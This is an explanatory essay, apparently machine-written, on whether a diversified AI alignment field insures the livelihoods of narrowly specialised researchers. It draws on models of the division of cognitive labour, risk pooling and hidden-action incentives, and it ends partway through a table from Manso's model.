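# Research portfolios as insurance for specialised alignment researchers

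## What it means to insure a research specialism

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems far more capable than today's. It is part of AI safety. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the technical work every year, defines AI safety as work meant to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Researchers try many approaches at once because, according to *AI risk intro 2*, they have no consensus on how to tackle alignment, or even on which parts of the problem matter most.

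A research agenda is a line of work with its own problem, methods and account of how it would make AI safer. One example is work on sparse autoencoders, which is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal activity into features that a person can recognise, hoping to spot deception among them. Another example is agent foundations, where researchers develop the mathematics and philosophy of concepts such as agency and optimisation, hoping to one day design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves.

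A specialism is the skills, knowledge and reputation a researcher builds up within one agenda. Somebody who has spent four years on sparse autoencoders knows how to train them efficiently, which features to distrust and whom to ask when the results look odd. Little of that helps with a proof in agent foundations. Agendas also go out of date. Sparse autoencoders, for example, have already lost favour with some of their backers.

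A common argument in the field is that researchers should feel free to specialise narrowly, because the field as a whole works on many agendas. If one agenda fails, another may work, and a researcher who hedges by learning a little of everything will probably contribute little to any of it. The argument treats the field's spread of people and money across agendas, its field-level portfolio, as a kind of insurance, but it is much less clear whom that insurance protects.

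### Where the claim comes from

Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that teams should work from different assumptions, since nobody knew what designs, algorithms or objectives future systems would have. She laid out several dimensions on which the assumptions differed, including whether future systems would resemble present ones, whether designers should spell out a concept such as "harm" or let the system learn it from human feedback, and whether a general AI would be one unified agent or an assembly of separately trained parts.

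On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She called its theoretical work somewhat controversial but defended it because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She wanted grantmakers to keep diversifying, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter. She also accepted that some of the research might turn out to be useless, but did not discuss what would then happen to the people who had done it.

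In the same year, Cotton-Barratt (2017), of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave a talk that applied the argument more directly to individuals. His portfolio was spread across possible arrival dates for radically transformative AI rather than across technical agendas. It might arrive within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later, and each case called for different work. If it is less than 10 years away, anyone planning to take a degree and then a doctorate is too late. With 25 years, people can build careers and whole academic fields. If it is more than 60 years away, he thought, the best anyone can do is build broad institutions that leave later generations better equipped.

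Cotton-Barratt rejected two simpler policies. People who do only what seems vaguely good in every scenario miss the best opportunities, which people notice only when they think about a concrete case. If everyone works on the likeliest scenario, they ignore how much more influence they might have over another one, and how quickly extra work on the same thing loses value. He proposed that the community discuss the ideal spread of work across scenarios together, and that each person then ask where the actual spread falls short and what they are comparatively good at. He said that most projects should have a main scenario in mind, and that maybe a person's "whole body of work" has one too. That remark describes the narrow bet, but he hedged it with "maybe" and added the condition that work for one scenario should not spoil the others. For example, someone who announces that AI is definitely five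 years away will have trouble being taken seriously in year fifteen.

Later versions returned to technical agendas. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, called for agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning they would not all fail for the same reason. By 2025 the comparison also covered careers, in the form of an index fund, which buys a small share of every company in a market. In this picture each person working on AI safety is a stock, some steady and some strange. On this view, a person who chooses an unusual path diversifies the fund and raises its expected return.

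Finance is an imperfect guide to research portfolios because investors diversify mainly to reduce swings in their wealth, often giving up some expected return to do it. A field whose only aim is to make catastrophe less likely has no separate reason to reduce swings in its results. It has reason to diversify because the fiftieth person on an agenda probably adds less than the fifth, people have different talents, and trying an approach teaches everyone something about whether it works. These reasons can fail when an agenda reduces risk only once it is fully mature, since ten half-finished agendas may then be worth less than one finished one.

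The index fund comparison also puts the researcher in the awkward position of being both an investor and an employee. An investor in the fund owns a slice of every company and barely notices when one goes bankrupt, but that company's staff do. As someone who wants AI to go well, the researcher has a stake in the whole portfolio, like the investor, but works in only one specialism, like an employee of one company.

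### The impact stake and the livelihood stake

A researcher has two stakes in an agenda. The impact stake is the outcome they care about for the world, whoever brings it about. The livelihood stake is what they personally stand to lose, including income, employability, credit and contacts.

The two respond to risk very differently, as an example about money shows. *Salary or startup?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which helps people do good with their careers, describes Sam, a software engineer at Google who is tempted to found a company. It uses figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who tracked thousands of American startups funded by venture capital. The founding team's shares were worth $9.2 million on average, but in two thirds of the companies they were worth less than $1 million. If Sam wants the money for himself, the average overstates what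 the shares are worth to him, because the first million would change his life far more than the ninth. Adjusted for ordinary levels of risk aversion, the $9.2 million gamble is worth about as much to a founding team as a certain $0.9 million, or less.

If Sam donates ten vaccines, the tenth goes to a tenth child, whereas a tenth pair of shoes would do him little good. So for money he intends to give away, a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000 is about as good as a certain $1,000, as long as his gifts stay small relative to the cause.

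Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk aversion* argues that altruists should be close to risk-neutral, caring about the average result and not much about the spread around it, because the returns to altruistic effort diminish much more slowly than the personal value of money does. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* adds that an altruistic investor has little reason to diversify, because other altruists "are doing the diversification for them". Applied to researchers, the same argument becomes advice to specialise.

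*Against much financial risk tolerance* discusses the idea that small donors can take unusual risks because their donations are a small share of the total. A commenter there objects that individuals make up the global portfolio, so a small donor has no reason to behave differently from a large one. Both are partly right. One small donor's loss barely changes the total, but a thousand small donors who copy each other's bet are equivalent to one large donor who puts all the money in one place. Likewise, a researcher can rely on other people's diversification only if the others are actually working on different things, which takes some checking.

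If they are, the argument holds, but only for the impact stake. A portfolio protects the field's result. If agent foundations comes to nothing and some other agenda makes AI safe, the specialist in agent foundations gets the world they hoped for but still has rent to pay. The portfolio gives them no money, posts or credit unless somebody has arranged for it to do so.

Sam's example doesn't show this difficulty, because if the company folds he can go back to being a software engineer, a job that still pays as well as when he left. A researcher whose specialism has become obsolete may also have lost part of their fallback. The size of that loss presumably varies a good deal, since someone who spent those years writing machine-learning code has more marketable skills than someone who spent them on theorems about idealised agents.

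Career advice tends to address both stakes without distinguishing them. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on how much risk talented young people should take, includes one heading saying that readers are probably too risk-averse "from an altruistic perspective" and another saying that they should build up cushion money. The two are compatible because the first concerns impact and the second concerns personal finances.

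### What is there to lose, and who can bear it?

When a specialism fails, the researcher's most obvious loss is income, as a grant ends or a post closes. Their skills also lose value, since few people will pay for mastery of a method that nobody uses. A hiring committee may give them less credit for papers on the abandoned technique, even if the discovery that it fails was useful to everyone else. And they lose contacts as colleagues, referees and mentors move to other agendas.

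Some of these are easier to replace than others. An employer can quickly restore a person's income by moving them to another team on the same salary, but the person has to earn a new reputation themselves. This may be harder the further they pivot, meaning move to work that differs from what they did before. The "pivot penalty" is the measured fall in the impact of research as its author moves further from earlier work.

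Three parties can bear the loss. The researcher bears it by living on savings and starting again as a junior. The employer bears it by paying a salary while the person learns something new and writing off expertise it had already paid for. The funder bears it by accepting that a grant produced nothing useful, and perhaps by adding a retraining grant, which supports a person for a limited time while they learn a new line of work.

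A specialist's security depends heavily on how long their funding lasts. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* observes that one-off or one-year grants are the norm in academia and philanthropy because funders hedge by backing more projects with less money each, over shorter periods. The essay asks for funding of two years or more, roles that look impressive on a CV, and pay that compares reasonably with pay elsewhere. Short grants let a funder drop a failing agenda quickly and cheaply, but they leave the researcher with most of the loss. Diversifying a field this way protects the funder's portfolio but can make each researcher in it less secure.

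*EA is risk-constrained*, a post addressed to the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it), came close to proposing that somebody sell insurance for research specialisms. It lists reputation, financial stability and the likelihood of having an impact as things people risk when they change careers, and it suggests insurance and pension funds for those who take such risks in order to do good.

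Not all the commenters were persuaded. One preferred that people save some money before making a risky decision, and saw no compelling reason to give to middle-class people in rich countries instead of saving lives. Another replied that a truly risky project might have a one-in-ten chance of success and take six months to test. Ten such attempts would take five years, and few people early in their careers have enough savings to last that long. Another exchange was about whether unfunded projects deserve help at all. The argument against was that if no organisation will pay for the work, perhaps nobody else believes in it, and that is a reason to choose something different. This is a fair test for a new project, but it fits the specialist less well, because their agenda did have backers, who encouraged them to go deep and later changed their minds.

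### Some terms from insurance

Anyone who tried to set up such a fund would run into problems that insurers named long ago.

Risk pooling means that many people share gains and losses, so that no one bears a whole loss alone. For example, a hundred farmers might each pay a little into a fund every year, which pays to rebuild any barn that burns down. A diversified research field pools impact in roughly this way without anyone organising it, because everyone who cares about the outcome shares in it. Researchers' livelihoods, however, are pooled only if someone deliberately arranges it.

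Pooling works best against separate risks, where trouble in one agenda doesn't make trouble in others more likely. A kitchen fire in a detached house, for example, doesn't damage the other houses on the street. Similarly, if the features found by sparse autoencoders turned out to misdescribe what a model is doing, the theorems of agent foundations would still be true.

A common shock damages many agendas or many backers at the same time. Kidd wanted agendas that fail separately, but noted in the same memo that new paradigms, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, greatly change researchers' picture of the threat and refocus their agendas. Arb Research describes one line of work that starts from a similar worry. Interpretability research is based on the assumption that AI will keep running as linear algebra on graphics chips. If later systems ran on something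 else, such as brain-like hardware, two of its standard tools would not carry over: probes, which read information out of a model's internal activity, and steering, which alters that activity to change behaviour. Specialists in both tools would lose the basis for their work at the same time, and specialists in sparse autoencoders very likely would too. A fund that insured only these people would cover three agendas, but a single change in hardware could lead to claims from all of them.

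The opposite is true of Cotton-Barratt's scenarios. Transformative AI cannot first arrive both within 10 years and after 60, so when one group's bet on the date fails, another group's succeeds. No pool could be easier to run for the impact stake, provided that the people who bet on the right date can do enough by themselves.

Moral hazard is the drop in effort or care that can follow when someone else covers the loss, as when a cyclist with full theft insurance stops using a second lock. A related idea is the principal-agent problem, in which a client hires someone whose aims differ slightly from their own and whose work they can't fully monitor. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives the example of divorce lawyers who charge by the hour and find small ways to prolong the dispute. Research is especially prone to this problem because its quality is hard to judge from outside. 80,000 Hours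 speculates that people who share an aim can cooperate more easily, and may even help each other without expecting anything back, as when someone mentors a newcomer only because they want the newcomer to succeed. If that is right, idleness should be a minor problem among alignment researchers. A bigger problem may be that a researcher with a secure salary can sincerely believe in a failing agenda for years, when a one-year grant would have forced them to consider alternatives.

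Adverse selection occurs when the people who most expect a loss are the keenest to join an insurance pool, as people with toothache are the first to ask about dental cover. Specialists usually know before any funder does that their agenda has stopped producing interesting results. If membership is voluntary and costs everyone the same, people in fading agendas have much more reason to join than people in thriving ones. The fund then pays out more than it planned, the price goes up, and the members least likely to need it leave first.

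## Theory: when a diversified field makes a narrow bet worthwhile

Philosophers of science studied how researchers divide up their work long before anyone raised the question about AI alignment. They asked how a community should distribute its researchers across rival methods, and what would lead individuals to choose that distribution when nobody is in charge. Their models are simple, but they show fairly precisely when it makes sense to take up an unpopular line of work because others are pursuing the popular one.

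### Why a community should split up even when its members agree

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, studying photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it. They have not found the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

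Kitcher also had real cases in mind, such as continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have proved that no available force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off with this stubborn minority, even if the arguments against them looked strong at the time.

To make the point precise, he gave each method a return function, p(n), which is the chance that the method delivers an answer if n people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody does, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling c, which stands for how promising the method is when there is no shortage of labour. In the simplest version,

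p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Each newcomer adds less than the one before.

Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed, which keeps the algebra short. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances. With N people available, it is highest when the number on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln c₁ − ln c₂) / 2k,

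where c₁ is the ceiling of the more promising method and c₂ the ceiling of the other. Some people should work on the less promising method whenever ln c₁ − ln c₂ is smaller than kN. In words, a split pays if there are many people, if the methods respond quickly to effort, or if the two ceilings are close.

Some illustrative figures, which are not Kitcher's, show how much dividing the chemists can help. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceilings are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. If everyone chooses crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 53 do crystallography and 47 build models, it has an 89% chance. Moving 47 chemists to model-building barely reduces crystallography's chance of success, because 53 crystallographers are enough to bring it close to its ceiling.

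### Why people who want credit spread out

Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country where chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's own chance is p(n)/n. Choosing a method is like buying a ticket in a lottery that may or may not pay out, and a crowded lottery is a worse buy. People therefore drift towards the less promising method until the odds are about equal. When methods respond quickly, this happens with roughly

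n* = c₁N / (c₁ + c₂)

people on the more promising one. In the example that is 67 crystallographers and 33 model-builders. The community's chance of success is within one percentage point of the best possible, although nobody was trying to help it.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why the first scientist to make a discovery gets all the credit, even if a rival was only days behind. He treated this priority rule as a device for allocating resources among research programmes. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that the rule draws scientists to the project most likely to succeed, but also to projects with fewer competitors, where they have a better chance of finishing first.

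Strevens argued that the priority rule, which rewards only the first success, works especially well where a second success adds little. That condition may not hold in alignment. A second solution would be worth much less if one agenda could make AI safe by itself. But if safety comes from several partial methods used together, the second and third still matter, and the rule rewards them too little.

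Credit can also be a very poor measure of what somebody contributed. Dynomight, in *Winner take all science*, points out that Linus Pauling, Rosalind Franklin or someone else would soon have published the structure of DNA if Watson and Crick had not. Watson and Crick became famous, but their decision to work on the problem arguably changed little. *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), a talk that presented an economic model of scientists' choices, reached mixed conclusions about the benefits of credit as a motive.

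### What a researcher who cares only about impact should do

Researchers who act only on the impact stake don't need a prize to spread out across methods. Each considers how much the community's chance of success would rise if they joined each method, which is their marginal contribution. In the example with 67 crystallographers and 33 model-builders, a newcomer who wants the prize would still choose crystallography, but one who wants the structure found would choose model-building, where an extra person raises the community's chance about fifteen times as much. If everyone chose by marginal contribution, the community would reach the best split.

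Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, describe a reward scheme that Strevens called Marge, which pays scientists according to their marginal contribution. A researcher whose only stake is impact behaves as though Marge were in force, whether or not anyone pays them.

This is also why such a researcher should be roughly neutral to risk. If the problem can only end up solved or unsolved, anyone who prefers it solved should choose whatever makes that more likely, however cautious they are, because there is no intermediate outcome to settle for. The chance that their own method fails matters only through its effect on the overall chance of a solution. Real outcomes come in degrees, so this is only approximately true.

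Kitcher called scientists "altruistically rational" if they would pursue a theory they think inferior because doing so serves the community's aims. He noted that this differs from the usual idea of a rational scientist and doubted that real people fully meet this standard. His model includes no payment to the chemists whose method fails.

That omission matters most when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose that each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, and that all 100 chemists are doing crystallography. If one leaves to build models, crystallography's chance of success doesn't fall, because it has 70 people to spare, and the community's chance rises by about 0.1 percentage points. A chemist who cares only about impact should therefore leave. But leaving cuts a chemist's own chance of the prize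 from 0.6% to 0.1%, so one who wants credit will stay. The impact stake and the livelihood stake conflict here, and a chemist who leaves for the sake of impact will almost certainly have no success to show for it.

Kitcher's remedy was for people to switch methods in groups. If a laboratory director switches and takes the graduate students along, the new method gets enough people to have a real chance. With the same figures, eight chemists who move together improve their odds of the prize, and others then have reason to follow. An alignment organisation could do the same by hiring a whole team into a neglected agenda, but an individual with a one-year grant cannot. However, Kitcher found that if a method would need the entire workforce to reach its highest chance of success, everyone should work on the more promising method.

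The case for specialising also assumes that a specialist achieves more on average than someone who knows a little of everything. Ngo (2023) gives this mixed support in *AGI safety career advice*, a guide for people who want to make artificial general intelligence safe. He thought that most research fails, including whole research directions, and that the few successes can matter enormously. That makes a long shot worth taking if skill and persistence improve the odds. He advised newcomers to AI governance to become expert in one topic, but added that they needn't stay with it.

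But Ngo also considered deep learning a shallow field, which people can enter with first-year university mathematics and decent coding skills. He thought alignment theory requires exceptional mathematical ability. If so, a few years on one method may give an empirical researcher less of a lead over newcomers than the same time gives a theorist. Ngo also thought that personal fit matters more than almost any other difference between jobs. A researcher may be right to choose a crowded agenda if they are much better at it, which Kitcher's model doesn't capture because its chemists are interchangeable.

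### A worked example of pooling

Suppose a specialist works on an agenda that succeeds with probability 0.2. The specialist gets 10 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, while a generalist gets 1.5 for certain. The specialist's expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so if the figures measure impact, specialising is the better choice.

Now suppose the figures measure pay, and the usefulness of pay to a person is its square root, so going from 1 to 4 helps them as much as going from 0 to 1. The generalist's pay has a usefulness of √1.5 = 1.22. The lone specialist's has an expected usefulness of 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, the same as a certain income of 0.4. On pay alone, the generalist's work is the better choice, even for someone who would happily take the bet for its impact.

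Suppose five specialists in five independent agendas agree to share everything equally. If one agenda succeeds, each person receives 10/5 = 2. If two succeed, each receives 4, and so on. The probability of exactly s successes is the number of ways to pick s agendas out of five, times 0.2^s × 0.8^(5−s).

| Agendas that succeed | Probability | Each person receives | Square root | Probability × square root |
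|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 2 | 1.414 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 4 | 2.000 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 6 | 2.449 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 8 | 2.828 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 10 | 3.162 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to 1.13. Each specialist is much better off than alone but still worse off than the generalist, mainly because there is a 33% chance that nobody succeeds and all five get nothing. With ten people in ten agendas, that chance falls to 11% and the same calculation gives 1.30. The specialists overtake the generalist, who gets 1.225, when the pool reaches eight people. Seven specialists get 1.222 each, and eight get 1.25. The figure can't rise above √2, or about 1.41, in a pool of any size, because sharing doesn't change the average, which stays at 2.0.

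If all the members work on the same agenda, they all receive 10 or all receive nothing, and each is back at 0.63 regardless of how many there are. Ten people split evenly between two agendas get 0.84 each, as two people would. The benefit of pooling depends on the number of agendas that can fail separately, so real shocks that hit several agendas at once reduce the protection a pool provides.

Suppose instead that ten specialists work on ten different agendas and don't share. The field is as diversified as before and just as likely to produce a success, but each specialist is back at 0.63.

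Sharing cannot make a bet worthwhile if its average payoff is too low. If the chance of success were 0.15, the specialist's expected value would be 1.5, the same as the generalist's, and no pool, however large, would make specialising the better choice for pay. The example also assumes that everyone works as hard after the agreement as before it, although colleagues cannot fully see each other's effort.

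### When nobody owns the portfolio

A researcher who relies on the field's diversification has to infer what others are working on from conversations, publications and job adverts, whereas an investor can look up what is in an index fund. Nobody has promised to keep any particular agenda staffed, either. The models of Kitcher and Strevens leave out this uncertainty, because in them every scientist knows how many people are working on each method.

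Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens without that knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists scattered at random over a space 35 units across, where distance represented difficulty of communication. Two projects had the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one was harder and needed more people. The scientists took turns choosing whichever project offered the larger reward for their marginal contribution. Muldoon and Weisberg varied only how far each scientist could see.

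When all the scientists could see one another, they divided themselves well between the two projects. When they could see no further than 12 units, a little over a third of the space, most chose the easier project, even though plenty of scientists were available for the harder one. When they could see less than 7 units, about an eighth of the space, none of the 500 scientists worked on the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg found similar shifts under many other settings, though scientists in denser populations didn't need to see as far.

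The likely reason is that an agent who sees 60 colleagues acts as if the field had only 60 people, and in a field that small everyone should work on the easier project. This is particularly relevant to altruists, because the simulated scientists chose projects by their marginal contribution, as a researcher who cared only about impact would, and still chose badly when they misjudged what the others were doing.

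Real researchers can do better than these agents. They can guess that the field is larger than their own circle, and alignment is small enough for published reviews to list much of the work. But such a list has to be current and show how many people are seriously working on each agenda. Otherwise, a well-known agenda with only one researcher left can be mistaken for one that is covered.

Effective altruists have disagreed about this within their own movement. A forum post criticised the habit of everyone picking the single option that looks best ("argmax"), and contrasted it with "softmax", where better options get more people but the others still get some. One reader accepted the theory but feared that others would take it as a reason to stay out of AI alignment, which he thought too few people went into. He thought that many of the movement's best thinkers were choosing grantmaking, philosophy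 or general research instead, which left AI short of people with good judgement. One of the post's writers replied that too few people in the world work on alignment, but too large a share of effective altruists do. Another reader had the opposite impression to the first, that whole areas were making slow progress because their best people kept leaving for alignment.

The participants were well informed and the community was fairly small, yet they couldn't agree on which part of it was short of talent. The argument against everyone choosing the same option is sound as long as each extra person adds less than the last. But acting on it requires knowing which options others are neglecting, and two of the participants would have sent the same newcomer in opposite directions.

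Weisberg reports simulations by Kevin Zollman of scientists who learn from each other's experiments. Groups in which each person heard from only two neighbours reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. However, in groups of ten, the fully connected groups that reached the truth did so about five times faster. Perhaps a field should publicise who is working on what, but be slower to let early results draw everyone to the same agenda.

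Researchers may also leave a gap that they can see. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) mentions an argument by Kummerfeld and Zollman that every scientist would prefer to leave risky experiments to others. If they all do so, no one works on the risky part of the portfolio. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that a good spread depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individuals adjusting to each other. In alignment, those institutions would include funders and employers, who can pay for the agendas that individuals avoid.

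### Are narrow niches already over-rewarded?

In much of academia, specialising may be the safer choice, not the riskier one as in the pooling example. A researcher argued in another forum discussion that people who settle into a niche can produce papers much faster because they already have working code, know the context well, and can see the easiest route to an acceptable result. He added that supervisors can teach the same method to their students, who then finish their doctorates sooner. He thought this makes breakthroughs less likely, because they tend to come from risky work that is unlike anything done before and often leads to dead ends. He said he wasn't sure he fully endorsed the claim.

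One reply agreed that academia rewards long-term specialisation too much but held that effective altruism values it too little. It argued that a community soon gains less from each extra generalist than from people with skills that are hard to acquire. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of narrowness. A researcher may stay in a popular niche because it is easy to publish there, or spend years on an agenda that few others think will work. A diversified field gives much more reason for the second choice than for the first, which adds one more person to a method that already has plenty.

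O'Connor's model suggests that the safer kind of narrowness can spread even if nobody chooses it. She simulated 100 laboratories, some conservative and some risk-taking. Conservative projects succeeded 80% of the time and earned 1 unit of credit. Risky projects succeeded less often but earned between 2 and 20 units, depending on the run. When old laboratories closed, students from successful laboratories founded replacements.

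Selection could favour risk, because a few risk-taking laboratories did so well that they placed students everywhere and spread their approach. But this depended on whether students inherited their supervisor's success along with the taste for risk. Where a success was hard to repeat, conservative laboratories had the advantage, because their students could reliably carry on the same work. O'Connor presents this as a way science could become more conservative, but does not claim that it explains what has happened.

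An independent alignment researcher in the same discussion had faced this choice himself. He had considered working in an area with good infrastructure and many potential collaborators, where he could publish steadily, expect more stable funding and move more easily into a job at an organisation. He decided against it because he believed enough other people would take that option, drawn by money and social incentives, and because directions that others had already published seemed more promising to them. He was producing less as a result, and he hoped grantmakers would take this into account when he next applied.

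## Theory: why a community cannot insure its members in full

A grantmaker who receives that researcher's next application cannot tell from a short list of publications alone whether the researcher worked hard on a difficult and neglected question or hardly worked. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, built a mathematical model around this ambiguity to explain why scientists, who largely write their own rules on hiring, funding and tenure, have not made risky research safe for the people who do it.

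### Paying people whose work nobody can watch

Economists call this a hidden-action or moral-hazard model. The researcher is the agent and the scientific community is the principal. The community sees results but not the work behind them, and decides how much credit, money and job security each kind of result earns.

Each researcher chooses an effort e and a risk r, both between 0 and 1. Risk is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher gives it full effort. More risk makes a null result more likely, but it also raises the average value of published results. More effort makes every good result more likely. Effort also places a burden on the researcher, c(e), which grows faster the harder they work. Risk adds nothing to this burden.

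The project then produces a result of scientific value v, which is zero if the result is unpublishable. The community rewards the researcher according to a schedule, w(v), and these rewards include jobs and prestige as well as pay. Researchers don't mind scientific risk for its own sake, but they dislike risk to their livelihoods. A researcher's payoff is the expected utility of their reward minus the disutility of their effort.

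The community chooses the pay schedule that gives its members the highest payoff, within three limits. A researcher can't earn less for a better result than for a worse one. Average pay can't exceed the budget the public provides, which grows with what the community discovers. And since nobody can order a researcher to work hard or take a risk, the schedule has to make those choices worthwhile for them (the incentive constraint).

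The cheapest way to encourage hidden behaviour is to pay more for results that are evidence of it. A null result is evidence of both risk-taking and neglect, because risky projects and neglected projects both fail more often. If the community paid in full for null results, nobody in the model would have a reason to work, so there would be no discoveries and no budget. It therefore has to pay extra for publishing, which pushes people towards safe projects. Very high rewards for major discoveries can draw them back to risky ones, but only by making their incomes more uncertain. FQxI's *Risky Business*, a later article on caution in science, observes that even the most forgiving colleagues will prefer a real paper to a story about a risk that didn't work out.

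Gross and Bergstrom prove that researchers take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. When effort also improves the quality of what gets published, they support the same conclusion with a numerical example and an argument but no proof, and they accept that there could be exceptions.

### What partial insurance looks like in numbers

In their simpler example, a project with effort e and risk r yields something publishable with probability e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r. Average productivity is therefore er(1 − r). It peaks at 0.25, when everyone gives full effort (e = 1) and takes a risk of one half, so half of all projects yield nothing publishable. The utility of pay is its square root, and the disutility of effort is 0.1e². The public pays the community exactly what it produces.

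If everyone could see what researchers did, the community would pay 0.25 to each person who worked fully and took the right risk, whatever the project's result. Their payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. The community could insure them in full in this way because it would know that a null result was bad luck.

When effort and risk are hidden, the community accepts productivity of about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum of 0.25. Gross and Bergstrom compare this with an imaginary planner who puts discoveries first and researchers' welfare second. The planner reaches the maximum but leaves the researchers worse off. In the table, the productivity figures and the payoff of 0.40 are theirs, and the other figures come from solving the equations in their example.

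| | Risk | Effort | Productivity | Pay for a null result | Researcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions visible | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Actions hidden, community sets pay | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.203 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Actions hidden, planner sets pay | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The community insures its members only partly. A null result earns about a third of average pay, and a barely publishable result earns about twice that. The planner, by contrast, pays no more for a barely publishable result than for a null one, and saves the money for major discoveries.

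A funder that paid only for breakthroughs in alignment would be in a similar position to the planner. It would also have to worry about researchers leaving for better options outside science, which the model allows for. Some alignment researchers, for example, can earn a good living as software engineers.

The example assumes that moderate risk-taking produces more science than caution does. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, a response to the paper from the Research on Research Institute, Curry wasn't sure that risk-takers are more likely to make important discoveries, though he said he hadn't looked closely at the evidence. If risk-takers aren't more likely to make them, a cautious field loses much less than it does in the example.

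### Employers can see more than funders

The most useful result for alignment is that if effort is visible and only risk is hidden, the community can insure researchers fully, just as it could if risk were visible too. It checks that people are working and pays them all equally, so nobody gains by choosing a safe project. Nobody gains by choosing the right risk either, so the model relies on indifferent researchers choosing what is best for science. Researchers with an impact stake have a reason to do that anyway.

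Gross and Bergstrom don't apply this to particular employers or funders, but it seems reasonable to infer that employers should be able to cover more of a specialist's loss than distant funders can. An employer who reads a researcher's code and notes and talks to them every week can usually tell bad luck from idleness, and so can keep paying the same salary after a null result. A distant funder who sees an annual report and a list of papers has to make renewal depend partly on output.

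Gross and Bergstrom's remarks about supervisors make this less certain. Academic supervisors can also see effort, but they mostly reward researchers according to how the wider scientific community regards their work. An alignment organisation that promoted people for citations would do the same. Many employers also depend on distant funders, and an organisation that has to show results every year may be unable to keep supporting a team through a long failure, even if its managers know how hard the team worked.

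Funders have their own reasons for caution. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, who reviewed research on why funders avoid risky science, point to pressure for quick results and the widespread use of publication statistics. Gross and Bergstrom note that some funders run programmes for risky research and then ask applicants what their previous grants produced. They think this apparent contradiction may be a reasonable compromise when output is all that a funder can verify. Funders will also learn less about effort from counting papers if AI tools make publishable ones easy to produce. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) argues that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever evaluators reward.

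One partial remedy is the Registered Report, in which a journal agrees to publish a study, before the results are known, as long as the researchers carry out the approved design. Gross and Bergstrom expect this to protect people who run surveys, trials and replications better than people who do mathematical or theoretical work. In alignment, it would presumably suit experiments on trained models better than agent foundations. Gross and Bergstrom also warn that the format may disadvantage people with unusual views, because colleagues have to approve the design first.

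A null result is also less ambiguous when a whole agenda fails. If one researcher gets nowhere with a method, they may have been lazy, but if five independent teams get nowhere, the method is the more likely cause. A community could therefore insure its members more generously against the collapse of an agenda than against their own poor results, with less loss of effort. The model doesn't cover this case. Such insurance would help least on agendas with only one or two people, who have nobody to be compared with, and these are often the neglected agendas that a diversified field most needs someone to take up.

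### Careers contain more than one project

The model makes two large assumptions, which Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge are unrealistic: each researcher attempts a single project, and all researchers are alike.

Mixing risky projects with safer ones should make risk easier for researchers to bear, but it helps narrow specialists less than it seems to. If all their projects depend on the same agenda, a run of small papers can lose its value at once.

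A longer relationship also lets the person paying wait to see what a failure leads to. Manso (2011) studied this in *Motivating Innovation*, using a two-period model in which each period ends in success or failure. In each period the agent can shirk, use a conventional method whose chance of success is known, or explore a new one whose chance is unknown. In his illustrative figures, shirking succeeds 25% of the time and the conventional method 50%. The new method has a 30% chance at first, which rises to 70% after an early success. After an early failure it falls to about 13%, so the agent should go back to the conventional method.

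With these figures, exploring isn't worthwhile for one agent over two periods, as it yields 0.86 successes on average, against 1 from the conventional method. It yields 0.2 fewer successes in the first period and 0.06 more in each later one, so it becomes worthwhile over five periods. It is also worthwhile over two periods if at least four people, including the explorer, can use what the explorer learns. Manso argues more generally that longer careers and larger teams justify more exploration, which is close to the argument for a diversified field.

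He then worked out the cheapest contracts that would get an agent to use each method. If an agent needs 1 unit of pay to offset the effort of a period of work with either method, and shirking takes no effort, his formulas give the following total pay.

| First period, second period | Pay to encourage the conventional method | Pay to encourage exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.3 |
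| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
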